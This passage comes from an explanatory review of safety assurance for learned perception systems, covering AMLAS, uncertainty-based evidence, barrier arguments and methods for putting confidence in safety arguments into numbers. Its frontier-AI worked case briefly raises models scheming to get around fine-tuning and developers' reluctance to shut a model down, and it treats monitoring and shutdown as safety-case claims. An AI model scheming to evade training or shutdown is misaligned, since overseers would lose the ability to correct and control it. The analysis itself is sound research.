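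This translation is probably a weak point, because a high average can hide poor performance on one of the three requirements. Paterson and colleagues say that a single threshold is rarely enough. They expect the developer to show that a model scoring 0.90 also meets the original requirements, but the example describes that work without carrying it out.

Pai derives a target more carefully, using the example of a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking for signs, so the limit is one failure in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety analysis allowed the network's missed signs to cause 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, partly because an average flight meets two signs. The system examines 12 images at a time and confirms a sign only if enough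 of them contain a detection, so the developer must also work out how often the network may miss the sign in a single image.

The last calculation is easy to get wrong because errors may not be independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the search drone photographs each walker ten times and detects the person in half the images. If the errors were independent, it would miss the walker in all ten images about once in 1,000 passes. But bracken that hides somebody in one image probably hides them in the next nine, so the true miss rate could be far higher.

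The second stage of the stop-sign example also covers robustness. The developer lists six features that could affect detection, such as rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, with three or four levels of each, and requires the model to reach its score of 0.90 across all of them. This gives up to 1,728 combinations, and at the data stage the specification requires images of every combination that can occur. The available images came from Germany but the car was for British roads, so staff had to remove irrelevant signs. There were also too few images of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. Checking the drone's images against a similar list of conditions would have revealed the lack of winter photographs before any trial flight.

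Training produces many candidate models, and the developer chooses one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections. Verification then uses deliberately difficult images that the developers have not seen, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. At deployment, the car needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware.

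Other teams have applied AMLAS to pedestrian emergency braking, advice on treating sepsis, and wildfire alerts. The wildfire case is the most similar to the search drone, because its two main hazards are missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. Deploying a system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed: the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue.

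These cases show that teams can follow the method in quite different fields. Paterson and colleagues report no comparison of reviewers or developers working with and without it. They also leave open how to set precise safety metrics and justify the data requirements. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS as largely conceptual, dependent on manual work and focused on development. AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before deployment, though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error.

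### Which evidence reduces which uncertainty?

AMLAS organises evidence by stage of development, while Burton and Herd organise it by the source of the uncertainty. Their approach makes it easier to see when a developer is collecting more evidence of the wrong kind.

| Source of uncertainty | Example for the drone | Evidence that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and task | Which clothes, postures and vegetation the detector will meet | A standard description of the domain; known causes of failure; safety analysis; observations in service |
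| Data | Whether the photographs cover those conditions and have correct labels | Coverage analysis; checks on labels; separate training and test data |
| Model | Whether the network copes with new images and small changes | Tests against each requirement; robustness analysis; tests on the real hardware |

Some evidence reduces one uncertainty and increases another. Synthetic images come with reliable labels, because the software that draws a walker also sets the walker's position, but the images may not look enough like a real moor.

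Burton and Herd also separate doubts that a developer can express in numbers from those that call for judgement, using four levels from the economist Sheila Dow. The lowest is natural variation. At the second, statistics can give a range for a result. For example, the drone's 185 detections in 200 passes (again, illustrative figures) suggest a true rate between about 88% and 95%, if the passes were independent and typical. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete, and evidence from summer flights alone is not. At the fourth, the developer may not know which features of walkers and moorland matter. More flights of the same kind narrow the statistical range but do little to reduce the doubts at the two higher levels.

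One suggested remedy for a pedestrian detector is to change the task so that the car detects every obstacle, human or not, and nobody has to define a pedestrian. The rescue team can't use this remedy because it would send people across the moor to every sheep and boulder. The team would have to narrow the operating domain instead.

A single failure rate can also hide large differences within the domain. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the domain into situations, such as combinations of weather and light, and estimates performance separately in each. Suppose, again for illustration, that 170 of the drone's passes were over short grass, with 165 detections, and 30 were over deep heather, with 20. The overall detection rate is still 92.5%, but it is 97% on grass and only 67% in heather. If half of all lost walkers lie in heather, the expected rate on real searches falls to about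 82%, below the 90% in Goal 1.

The method also records the uncertainty about each situation. For a result with two outcomes, this is usually 2/(n + 2) after n observations, which gives about 1% for grass, 6% for heather and 100% for snow, where the drone has never flown. Herd and colleagues tested the approach on a detector trained on driving images, and report that the separate estimates revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single rate had hidden. The approach assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, so the team has to choose the right divisions, such as separating grass from heather, because the calculation doesn't find them.

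Burton's more recent work suggests that the central problem remains open. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), written for a 2026 symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti examine how assuring autonomous AI systems differs from assuring conventional safety-critical ones. They look for extensions to conventional methods and claim only that a combination of these "may go some way" towards closing the gaps. They also look for a framework that joins many kinds of evidence, whereas the 2019 work examined how much one kind of test could contribute.

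### Certification by measured uncertainty

A different proposal uses an AI system's measurements of its own uncertainty as evidence for certification. *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026), written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, suggests maturity scales for grading systems that act in the physical world. Its sample scale for robustness has five levels. At the first, developers make informal claims after a few tests. The third requires systematic tests with measured limits on performance, the fourth adds statistical guarantees, and the fifth requires mathematical proofs that together cover the whole system.

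Their case study is a system that detects intruding drones. They run a group of models, called an ensemble, on the same image and treat disagreement among the models as a sign of uncertainty. When uncertainty is high, they generate more synthetic images like the ones that caused it, retrain the models and measure again. Uncertainty could also trigger action while the system is in use, such as asking a human to look at the image.

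The evidence so far is slight. Darling and colleagues report that the model was more often wrong when its uncertainty was high, but they do not give the strength of this correlation, the error rate or the number of test images. The one threshold they mention, an uncertainty below 0.3 in specified weather, is an example of a possible requirement. They have not yet established which features cause the uncertainty, where to set thresholds, or how to convert a finding such as "high uncertainty in forested terrain at dusk" into a maturity score.

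Even if uncertainty correlates strongly with error, a detector can still make mistakes without being uncertain. Suppose the search drone's detector misses 100 walkers and is uncertain about 80 of them. Asking the operator to check uncertain images might recover many of the 80, but it would not recover the other 20. Models trained on the same photographs may well agree on the same mistake. Measured uncertainty therefore seems more useful for finding gaps in the data and deciding when to ask for help than as the main evidence that a detector is safe.

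*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also proposes levels, from T0 to T5, but they only grade the strength of claims about a particular system in a particular setting. They are meant for comparison and research planning, and explicitly not for certification.

### Arguing from the barriers around the system

The developer can also argue that other safeguards will prevent harm when a component fails. Clothier, Denney and Pai do this for small drones in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, drawing on NASA flights. Their safety case combines structured arguments with bow-tie diagrams. The "top event" at the centre of a bow tie is the moment when control of a hazard is lost. Lines connect it to possible causes on the left and possible consequences on the right. Barriers on the left-hand lines prevent the top event, and those on the right limit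 the harm if it happens.

In one NASA operation, drones flew beyond the pilot's sight, up to 700 feet above a sparsely populated part of California's Central Valley. The top event was loss of safe separation from a crewed aircraft because a drone left its permitted area or another aircraft entered it. The barriers included surveillance, avoidance manoeuvres, an independent means of aborting the flight, and emergency procedures.

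Clothier and colleagues arrange the argument in five tiers:

1. All the hazards of the operation are under control.
2. For each hazard, every route to harm carries an acceptable risk.
3. On each route, the barriers together reduce the risk enough.
4. Each barrier does its job.
5. Each device or procedure within a barrier, such as a radar, is effective and reliable.

The third tier depends heavily on independence. Suppose the search drone's detector misses 10 walkers in 100, and a volunteer who later checks the recorded images misses 30 in 100 (illustrative figures). If the errors are independent, both will miss only 3 in 100. If the detector mostly misses people under bracken, the volunteer will probably miss them too, and both could miss as many as 10 in 100. A thermal camera might be a better second barrier because it fails for different reasons. Clothier and colleagues would defend independence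 by analysing shared causes of failure and by using different data and implementations.

NASA's safety case used bow ties, with structured arguments for the critical barriers, and the regulator approved the flights. The approval shows that a regulator will accept a case for a bounded operation in which the argument relies on several safeguards rather than on the reliability of one component. It doesn't show that a learned detector can serve as a barrier, because the barriers in the example relied on means such as radar and piloting. It also doesn't test the full five-tier framework, which came later.

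### Is a convincing argument possible for complex perception?

Burton and Herd think a developer may eventually make a convincing case for a system whose behaviour is well understood, even if its environment and task are uncertain. The same may be true of an opaque network with a simple, well-defined task. If the environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, they find a convincing argument "not conceivable" with the methods available in 2023. In their review of earlier work, they describe a convincing case from 2021 for a simple learned function in a car's chassis control, where the relevant properties of both the model and its surroundings could be established with high certainty.

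Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that, as systems come to contain more AI, assurance has moved from "safe use of AI" towards "safe AI", which is the opposite of what it needs. Paterson and colleagues partly agree. Although AMLAS produces a case for a single component, they insist that safety belongs to the whole system and that developers must combine AMLAS with methods that cover the rest.

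Pai's airport example shows how much the surrounding system can help. The network is allowed to miss a sign far more often than if it were the only protection, because the pilots are already looking. This allowance is justified only while they keep looking. If they come to depend on the warning, a missed sign is no longer a minor failure and the target is too lenient.

Monitors raise a similar problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) considers how out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike those in the training data, can contribute to a safety case. But Burton and Herd observe that a developer who can't fully define the normal inputs will also struggle to define the abnormal ones, and that the monitor is hard to test because abnormal inputs are rare. The monitor is therefore subject to some of the uncertainty it was meant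 to remove. A fallback also has to be safe, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, for which an immediate stop may be dangerous.

The case for bounded systems is nevertheless stronger at present. A developer cannot use any of the methods described here to establish that a complex detector will work across an open environment, but can often show that a particular error will do limited harm. For example, the rescue team could decide never to rule out an area just because the drone found nobody there. If the drone missed a walker, the rescue would take longer, but the search on foot would still cover the area. This rule would make the drone less useful, because the drone could change the order in which people search the moor but not reduce the area they have to cover.

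## Can confidence in an argument be expressed as a number?

Confidence in an argument can be expressed as a number, and the arithmetic is fairly simple. The number's usefulness is less clear, because nobody has shown that such numbers are accurate enough for deciding whether a system should operate.

Both words and numbers can mislead people about confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give an example of each in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the disaster. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious worries about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of this uncertainty.

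### Confidence as a probability

Confidence in a claim is the probability an assessor assigns to the claim being true, and doubt is one minus that probability. The probability is subjective, meaning it describes the assessor's belief. Someone with 80% confidence in a claim should be as willing to rely on it as on drawing a red ball from a bag where 80 of the 100 balls are red.

Goal 1 of the search drone's case states that the drone raises an alert for at least 90 in 100 people. Confidence in that claim is a separate number from the rate. An assessor might, for example, be 80% confident that the claim is true. The developer can often claim a lower rate with more confidence, or a higher rate with less. The same evidence would justify more confidence in a claim of at least 85 in 100.

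The assessor estimates the probability of each claim at the bottom of the argument, given its evidence. A high probability doesn't prove that the evidence is good, because the assessor may have believed the claim already. Bloomfield and Rushby also compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose, for illustration, that before the trial flights the assessor thinks it equally likely that the drone does or doesn't meet Goal 1. A drone that meets it would pass the trials 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 20% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a pass raises confidence to

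0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 83%.

If the volunteers were so easy to see that even an inadequate drone would pass 90% of the time, the same trial report would raise confidence only from 50% to 51%.

### Rules for combining confidence

An assessor who has a confidence figure for each subclaim needs a way to calculate confidence in the claim that the subclaims support. Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example with three subclaims, where the assessor's confidence is 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, so the doubts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

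If the parent claim needs all three subclaims, the argument for it fails when at least one of them is false. The probability of this is at most the sum of the three doubts, 0.45, so confidence is at least 0.55. This bound, called the sum of doubts, holds however the subclaims depend on one another. Confidence is lowest when no two subclaims are ever false together, because then the doubts don't overlap.

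If the subclaims are independent, the assessor can multiply the confidences, which gives 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.612. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts, but no longer recommend them for general use, because both methods give a lower confidence with every claim an author adds. Under the product, an argument with three independent claims at 95% comes to 86%, while a more thorough one with 20 claims at 99% comes to 82%. The shorter argument may have the higher figure only because its author left some doubts out.

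Sometimes the truth of one subclaim affects the probability of the next. The assessor then estimates each subclaim's probability assuming the previous ones are true. In the example, the first subclaim has a probability of 0.9, the second has a probability of 0.89 if the first is true, and the third has a probability of 0.95 if both are. The probability that all three are true is therefore 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761.

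Diverse evidence needs a different rule, since each subclaim offers its own grounds for believing the parent. Suppose engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run but might do so after a fault. They test the program and also use static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Bloomfield and Rushby treat each way the parent claim could be false as a "concern". If testing eliminates 95% of the concerns and static analysis independently eliminates 90%, a tenth of the remaining 5% is left, so the final doubt is 0.5%. This rule, called the product of doubts, gives a confidence of 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) = 0.997 for the three subclaims.

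That answer depends heavily on whether the lines of evidence are independent. If the strongest line already covers every concern that the other two eliminate, those two add nothing and confidence stays at 0.9. The range is even wider with weaker evidence. Two subclaims at 49% give 74% if they are independent, but the result could be anywhere from 49% to 98% if they are not.

A weighted average applies when each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard or one kind of weather. The assessor estimates confidence within each part and weights it by that part's share of the risk. The three subclaims average 0.85 with equal weights and 0.865 with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%.

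| Rule | Assumption about the subclaims | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All needed; any dependence possible | at least 0.55 |
| Product | All needed; independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | All needed; each estimated given the previous ones | 0.761 |
| Average | Separate parts of the problem, with equal weights | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | Separate parts, weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.865 |
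| Highest single figure | Diverse evidence that overlaps completely | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | Diverse evidence with independent coverage | 0.997 |

The spread from 0.55 to 0.997 comes partly from dependence and partly from what the subclaims mean. Suppose 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 are the assessor's confidence that the drone will raise an alert, that the operator will act on it and that the party will arrive in time. A rescue needs all three, so the conditional chain applies. If the numbers instead come from three independent records, each supporting the claim that the trial flights used detector version 3.2, the product of doubts is suitable. Picking the wrong rule can make a weak argument look excellent. Where the dependence is unknown, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules to see how much the answer changes.

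The average is particularly easy to misuse. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from all other cases, including both together. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. This is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system will cope with whichever situation arises. But if the parent claim is that every hazard is under control, one false subclaim makes it false, so confidence in it can't exceed 80%.

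If a step depends on a side-claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by their confidence in that side-claim. If they are 90% confident that testing and static analysis are diverse enough, the 99.5% confidence in the claim about unreachable code falls to about 89.5%. This is below the 95% that testing alone provided, which seems too low because the engineers would still have the test results even if the two methods turned out to share a weakness.

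### Bayesian networks and the unreliable oracle

Software testing has a more complicated kind of dependence. Every test needs an oracle, the standard for deciding whether the program passed. Engineers derive both the program and the oracle from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can produce both a faulty program and an oracle that does not detect the fault.

A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node affects the probability of another. Bloomfield and Rushby draw arrows from the specification to the system and the oracle, and from both of these to the test result. The assessor then supplies probabilities for each node:

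- The specification is correct with a probability of 99%.
- The system is correct with a probability of 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it isn't.
- The oracle is usually correct if the specification is, but almost never if the specification is wrong.
- With a correct oracle, a correct system always passes and a faulty one passes 5% of the time. A bad oracle is much less reliable in both cases.

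Their software calculates that a faulty system passes its tests 33% of the time. The oracle is bad in about 3% of cases across all systems, but in about 35% of cases among faulty ones, because a fault in the system is a sign that the specification may be wrong. An assessor who treated the system and the oracle as independent would expect only about 8% of faulty systems to pass.

They then add a check on whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests based on it are likely to reveal errors. Correct specifications get a high rating 95% of the time and incorrect ones 20% of the time. If engineers test only systems with highly rated specifications, the share of faulty systems with a bad oracle drops to about 10%, and the share that pass drops to 13%.

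The published inputs do not quite produce these results. In the printed table, a bad oracle passes 30% of faulty systems, which would give about 14% and 8%. Getting 33% and 13% requires it to pass about 86%. Screening helps in either case. Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked the inputs "from the air", so none of the percentages describes real software.

The example also shows that a high confidence figure can make a weak test look strong. After a pass, and before any screening, the network gives 99.5% confidence that the system is correct, but it would have given 98.5% without the test. If the system fails the test, the probability that it is correct is still 59%.

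In the drone's trials, the oracle was the rule for counting a detection. If the specification sets no limit on how late an alert may arrive, the programmers may write software that raises late alerts, and the staff may count those alerts as successes. An assessor who multiplied confidence in the software by confidence in the count would miss that both errors can come from the same omission.

Someone has to work out these connections, because the argument doesn't contain them. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise methods that convert an argument into a network automatically, because these methods add complexity without the information about dependence that would justify it. Bloomfield and Rushby use the simple rules by default and would draw a network only where the dependence is complicated.

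### A worked case from frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the older Assurance 2.0 rules to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that, if a new type of attack appears, the company will detect it and take its AI model offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must update the safety case within five more days, and the company must take the model offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

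Confidence in these subclaims is 48%, 81% and 56%, and the product is about 22%. The three doubts add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero, which means only that this rule can't guarantee any confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that the product is exactly right here because each estimate already assumes that the previous step has succeeded.

The inputs are invented for illustration, so 22% isn't an estimate of any company's readiness. The original calculation also includes an 80% side-claim that no time is lost between the steps, which reduces the result to 17%.

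This part of the case has seven elements: three judgements about evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays. By the same arithmetic, 95% confidence overall would require about 99.3% confidence in each element. A complete safety case would have many more elements, so each would need an even higher figure. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% confident that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day.

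The paper also describes an attempt to get such estimates from language models. It adapts the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a probability separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The panel consisted of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which shared 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst. They answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close together. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

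The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched the actual frequency of events better than the forecasts on Metaculus did. The copies tended to be wrong more often when they disagreed more, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.053).

The panel then considered eight possible defeaters in the cyberattack case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being valid, including the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, a 19% chance. Over ten repetitions, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points.

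This is good evidence that the procedure is repeatable. It is much weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because 50 copies of one model share the same training, whatever their assigned roles, and can make the same mistake. The forecasting questions also had known answers, whereas nobody could check the estimates for the defeaters. The panel did not produce the 48%, 81% and 56% figures.

### Separating doubt from ignorance

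A probability of 50% can mean that strong evidence is evenly balanced or that there is almost no evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by having an assessor divide a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities. For a blurred picture of a traffic light, the assessor might put some weight on "red", some on "red or yellow" and some on "any colour".

A true-or-false claim needs only three weights. Suppose the drone's trial report justifies a weight of 0.6 on Goal 1 being true and 0.1 on its being false, with 0.3 left undecided. The belief in Goal 1 is then 0.6, and its plausibility is 0.9, which is 1 minus the weight against it.

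Dempster's rule combines independent sources. Suppose the rescue team's own trial puts 0.5 on true and 0.2 on false, and leaves 0.3 undecided. Both sources may favour the claim, or one may favour it while the other is undecided, so the combined weight in favour is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63.

In the remaining combinations, one source supports the claim and the other contradicts it. These combinations have a total weight of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.17. The rule discards this weight and divides the other weights by 0.83, which gives 0.76 for the claim, 0.13 against it and 0.11 undecided.

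A reviewer might well want to investigate the disagreement that the rule removes. Researchers have proposed many other combination rules, and subjective logic is a related method that separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such methods may help in judging evidence, but reject them for the rest of the argument because using them means judging logical soundness, counter-evidence and strength all at once.

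Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, avoid numbers altogether. They object that a probability does not show how much knowledge supports it, and that this information is lost as the numbers move up the argument. In their method, a claim is true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict. The evidence must point clearly in one direction, have an uncontroversial interpretation, and come from a trusted source and a recognised method. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, unless someone can reliably control it and treat it as an assumption.

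Their example is software that looks for cracks in photographs. It matches human experts on a set of test images, and the knowledge behind that claim is strong. But experts may find more cracks by inspecting the real structure than by looking at photographs, and nobody has settled this doubt. The top claim, that the software is as good as a close physical inspection, is therefore uncertain.

The drone's case would get the same verdict, because nobody knows whether volunteers resemble lost walkers. That verdict reflects the lack of knowledge, but it doesn't help the developer choose between two uncertain arguments. Hafver and colleagues say that a version of their rule that uses probabilities could show which uncertainties matter most. They advise against it because it would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested their method on real cases.

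### Graydon and Holloway's objections

The most thorough criticism comes from Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers who examined twelve methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. Most of the proposals relied on a single example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed the examples slightly to see whether the answers remained plausible, and found counterexamples to nine methods. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this test.

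One counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues. The assessor rates the sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty of each item of evidence, and the method combines these ratings. It treats an argument as acceptable if the top claim's sufficiency is higher than its uncertainty.

Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. They first assumed good evidence about hazard 20, with a sufficiency of 0.8, and then very bad evidence, with a sufficiency of 0.05 and an insufficiency of 0.90. Finally, they kept the bad evidence but described hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard.

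| Version of the argument | Sufficiency of the top claim | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence for hazard 20 | 0.801 | 0.099 |
| 21 hazards, bad evidence for hazard 20 | 0.765 | 0.096 |
| Hazards 1 to 19 merged, bad evidence for hazard 20 | 0.079 | 0.868 |

In the second version, the method accepts the system despite strong evidence that one hazard is not under control, because the good evidence about the others outweighs it. In the third version, the method rejects the same system on the same evidence, so the verdict depends on how an engineer divided up the list.

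Another counterexample concerns a Bayesian method by Zhao and colleagues. When confidence that the list of hazards is complete drops from 99.9% to 0.1%, the method's resulting confidence that the system is safe drops only from 90.0% to 86.4%. But somebody who almost entirely distrusts the list has little reason to believe that the system is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have resolved the defeaters and judged the argument logically sound. Reviewers would never accept the subclaim about hazard 20, so the calculation would not begin. They would reject the incomplete hazard list for the same reason. Even if someone calculated confidence anyway, multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim would reduce the result almost to zero.

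This answers the extreme cases well, but the moderate ones less well. Suppose reviewers accept 20 subclaims at 95% and one at 70%. The weak subclaim lowers the average only to about 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that logical assessment does not distinguish a barely acceptable subclaim from a strong one, and say that the numbers should help to expose the weak one. The numbers can do so if the reader looks at the individual figures as well as the top-level one.

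Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about dividing hazards is weaker. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and say that confidence in each smaller part would be lower. This is plausible for a test campaign split into ten smaller ones, but a narrow claim about a hazard may be just as easy to support as a broad one. Their own weighted average is a better solution, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten new subclaims share the original one's weight.

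Neither reply deals with the broader objection that there is hardly any evidence that these numbers are accurate. Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts to collect such evidence. In the first, Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students judge the steps of an argument on a five-point scale. The students' judgements typically differed from the method's results by about 0.7 to 1.1 points, and when they judged the same step twice, their own answers differed by almost as much. Graydon and Holloway found this encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had apparently used the same answers to set up the method and to test it. The second attempt measured only whether safety experts liked a different method. After a presentation, 13 of 21 experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral.

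Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests that would be more informative. A method should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and when it is applied to different but acceptable arguments about the same system. Systems that receive higher confidence should also have fewer accidents. This last test would need a large historical record, and safety arguments are usually confidential. Bloomfield and Rushby's rules are simpler and better explained than many of the earlier ones, but their report contains only worked examples, not these tests.

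### What practitioners think

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2025). According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or an unclear one. The sceptics doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number, or that the results would be trustworthy. The supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

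Few practitioners seem to use the methods researchers write about. No more than two of the 19 practitioners interviewed mentioned any one of Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory as a way of gaining confidence. The participants generally preferred qualitative methods. They also complained about the extra work, the lack of guidance and the difficulty of interpreting subjective results. Nineteen interviews can't show how common these opinions are across the industry, but the complaints are similar to Graydon and Holloway's criticisms.

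### Comparing arguments and finding weak steps

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods, and the papers on more than half of them present the result as a basis for deciding whether a system is safe enough to operate. The researchers behind Assurance 2.0 propose a more modest use for the numbers from their software tool, CLARISSA, which colours each part of an argument according to the doubt in it. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation about the tool, describes the numbers as a way to track strong and weak parts, assess the remaining risks and compare arguments, and expressly excludes using them for overall decisions.

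Comparison is useful where different components need different amounts of assurance. Aviation, for example, grades software from level A to level E by how serious a failure would be. Bloomfield and Rushby want a sound argument at every level, but would accept less demanding evidence where the risk is lower. Calculating confidence with both the more and the less demanding evidence shows roughly how much is lost by accepting the latter.

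They also show how to include doubt about the argument in a risk estimate. The assessor averages the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, weighted by confidence in the argument. Suppose the drone misses 10% of walkers if the argument is right and 40% if it is wrong. With 90% confidence in the argument, the expected miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. The rescue team might plan for 13% instead of 10%, though the 40% is largely a guess.

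The numbers can also help a developer decide what to investigate next. In the cyberattack case, settling the doubt about how quickly monitoring detects an attack would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while settling the doubt about whether the company would follow its shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. These figures are also invented, but if they were right, investigating detection speed would matter more.

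The drone's developer could make a similar calculation. Suppose the developer is 95% confident that the trial report is accurate, 90% confident that the operating domain is described correctly, and 60% confident that lost walkers are as easy to detect as the volunteers were. If the three claims are independent and the case needs all of them, overall confidence is 51%. A further audit of the report might raise the first figure to 99% and overall confidence to 53%. Trials with volunteers dressed and placed like past casualties might instead raise the last figure to 80% and overall confidence to 68%.

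The 51% figure is not very reliable. The conclusion that the new trials are a better choice than the audit is much more reliable, because even a perfect audit could raise the total only to 54%. The trials would still be the better choice if the developer's 60% were really 50% or 70%, provided they raised that figure by more than a few points.

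## How much can a record of safe operation prove?

A developer can argue that a system which has safely completed many flights or journeys in service will continue to operate safely. This argument is attractive for learned components because it doesn't require anyone to understand how they work. Its strength depends on how rare accidents are supposed to be and on whether the system and its surroundings stay the same.

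### Counting miles without an accident

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability p of an accident in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability of driving n miles without an accident is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below p, the developer needs enough miles that a vehicle with a rate of p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

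(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For example, a rescue team would need about 30,000 flights without an injury to show that its search drone injures somebody on fewer than one flight in 10,000. At an illustrative 200 flights a year, this would take 150 years.

The 95% confidence here describes how hard the test is for a bad system to pass. It isn't the probability that the claim is true, which is what an assessor's confidence expresses. If nearly all the systems that take the test are bad, many of those that pass will be bad too.

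In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

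This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. By the same reasoning, one fatal accident raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, or 435 million miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs more than 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement, it needs 215 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the cars match human drivers on injuries takes only 3.9 million miles without one, and showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million. Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles autonomously when Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

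The problem is older than self-driving cars. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that some requirements are too strict for any feasible amount of testing to confirm. According to their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they wrote the paper in response to a requirement that certain critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule, confirming that rate would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Software that failed 1,000 times as often as allowed would still have a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 hours of testing without a failure.

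Industries deal with this limit differently. Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good development practice for software without asking for a statistical demonstration. The British nuclear regulator also asks for independent checks, including statistical testing. It can do so because each protection system in a nuclear plant is one of several layers, so no single layer has to be extraordinarily reliable.

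Another response is to count something more frequent than accidents. Companies testing cars with a safety driver used to report disengagements, the occasions when the driver took over from the software. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) forecast disengagements from 51 months of data from Waymo, which grew out of Google's project. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but warn against treating them as a measure of safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements can fall partly because drivers fail to take over when they should.

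### Starting from a partial belief

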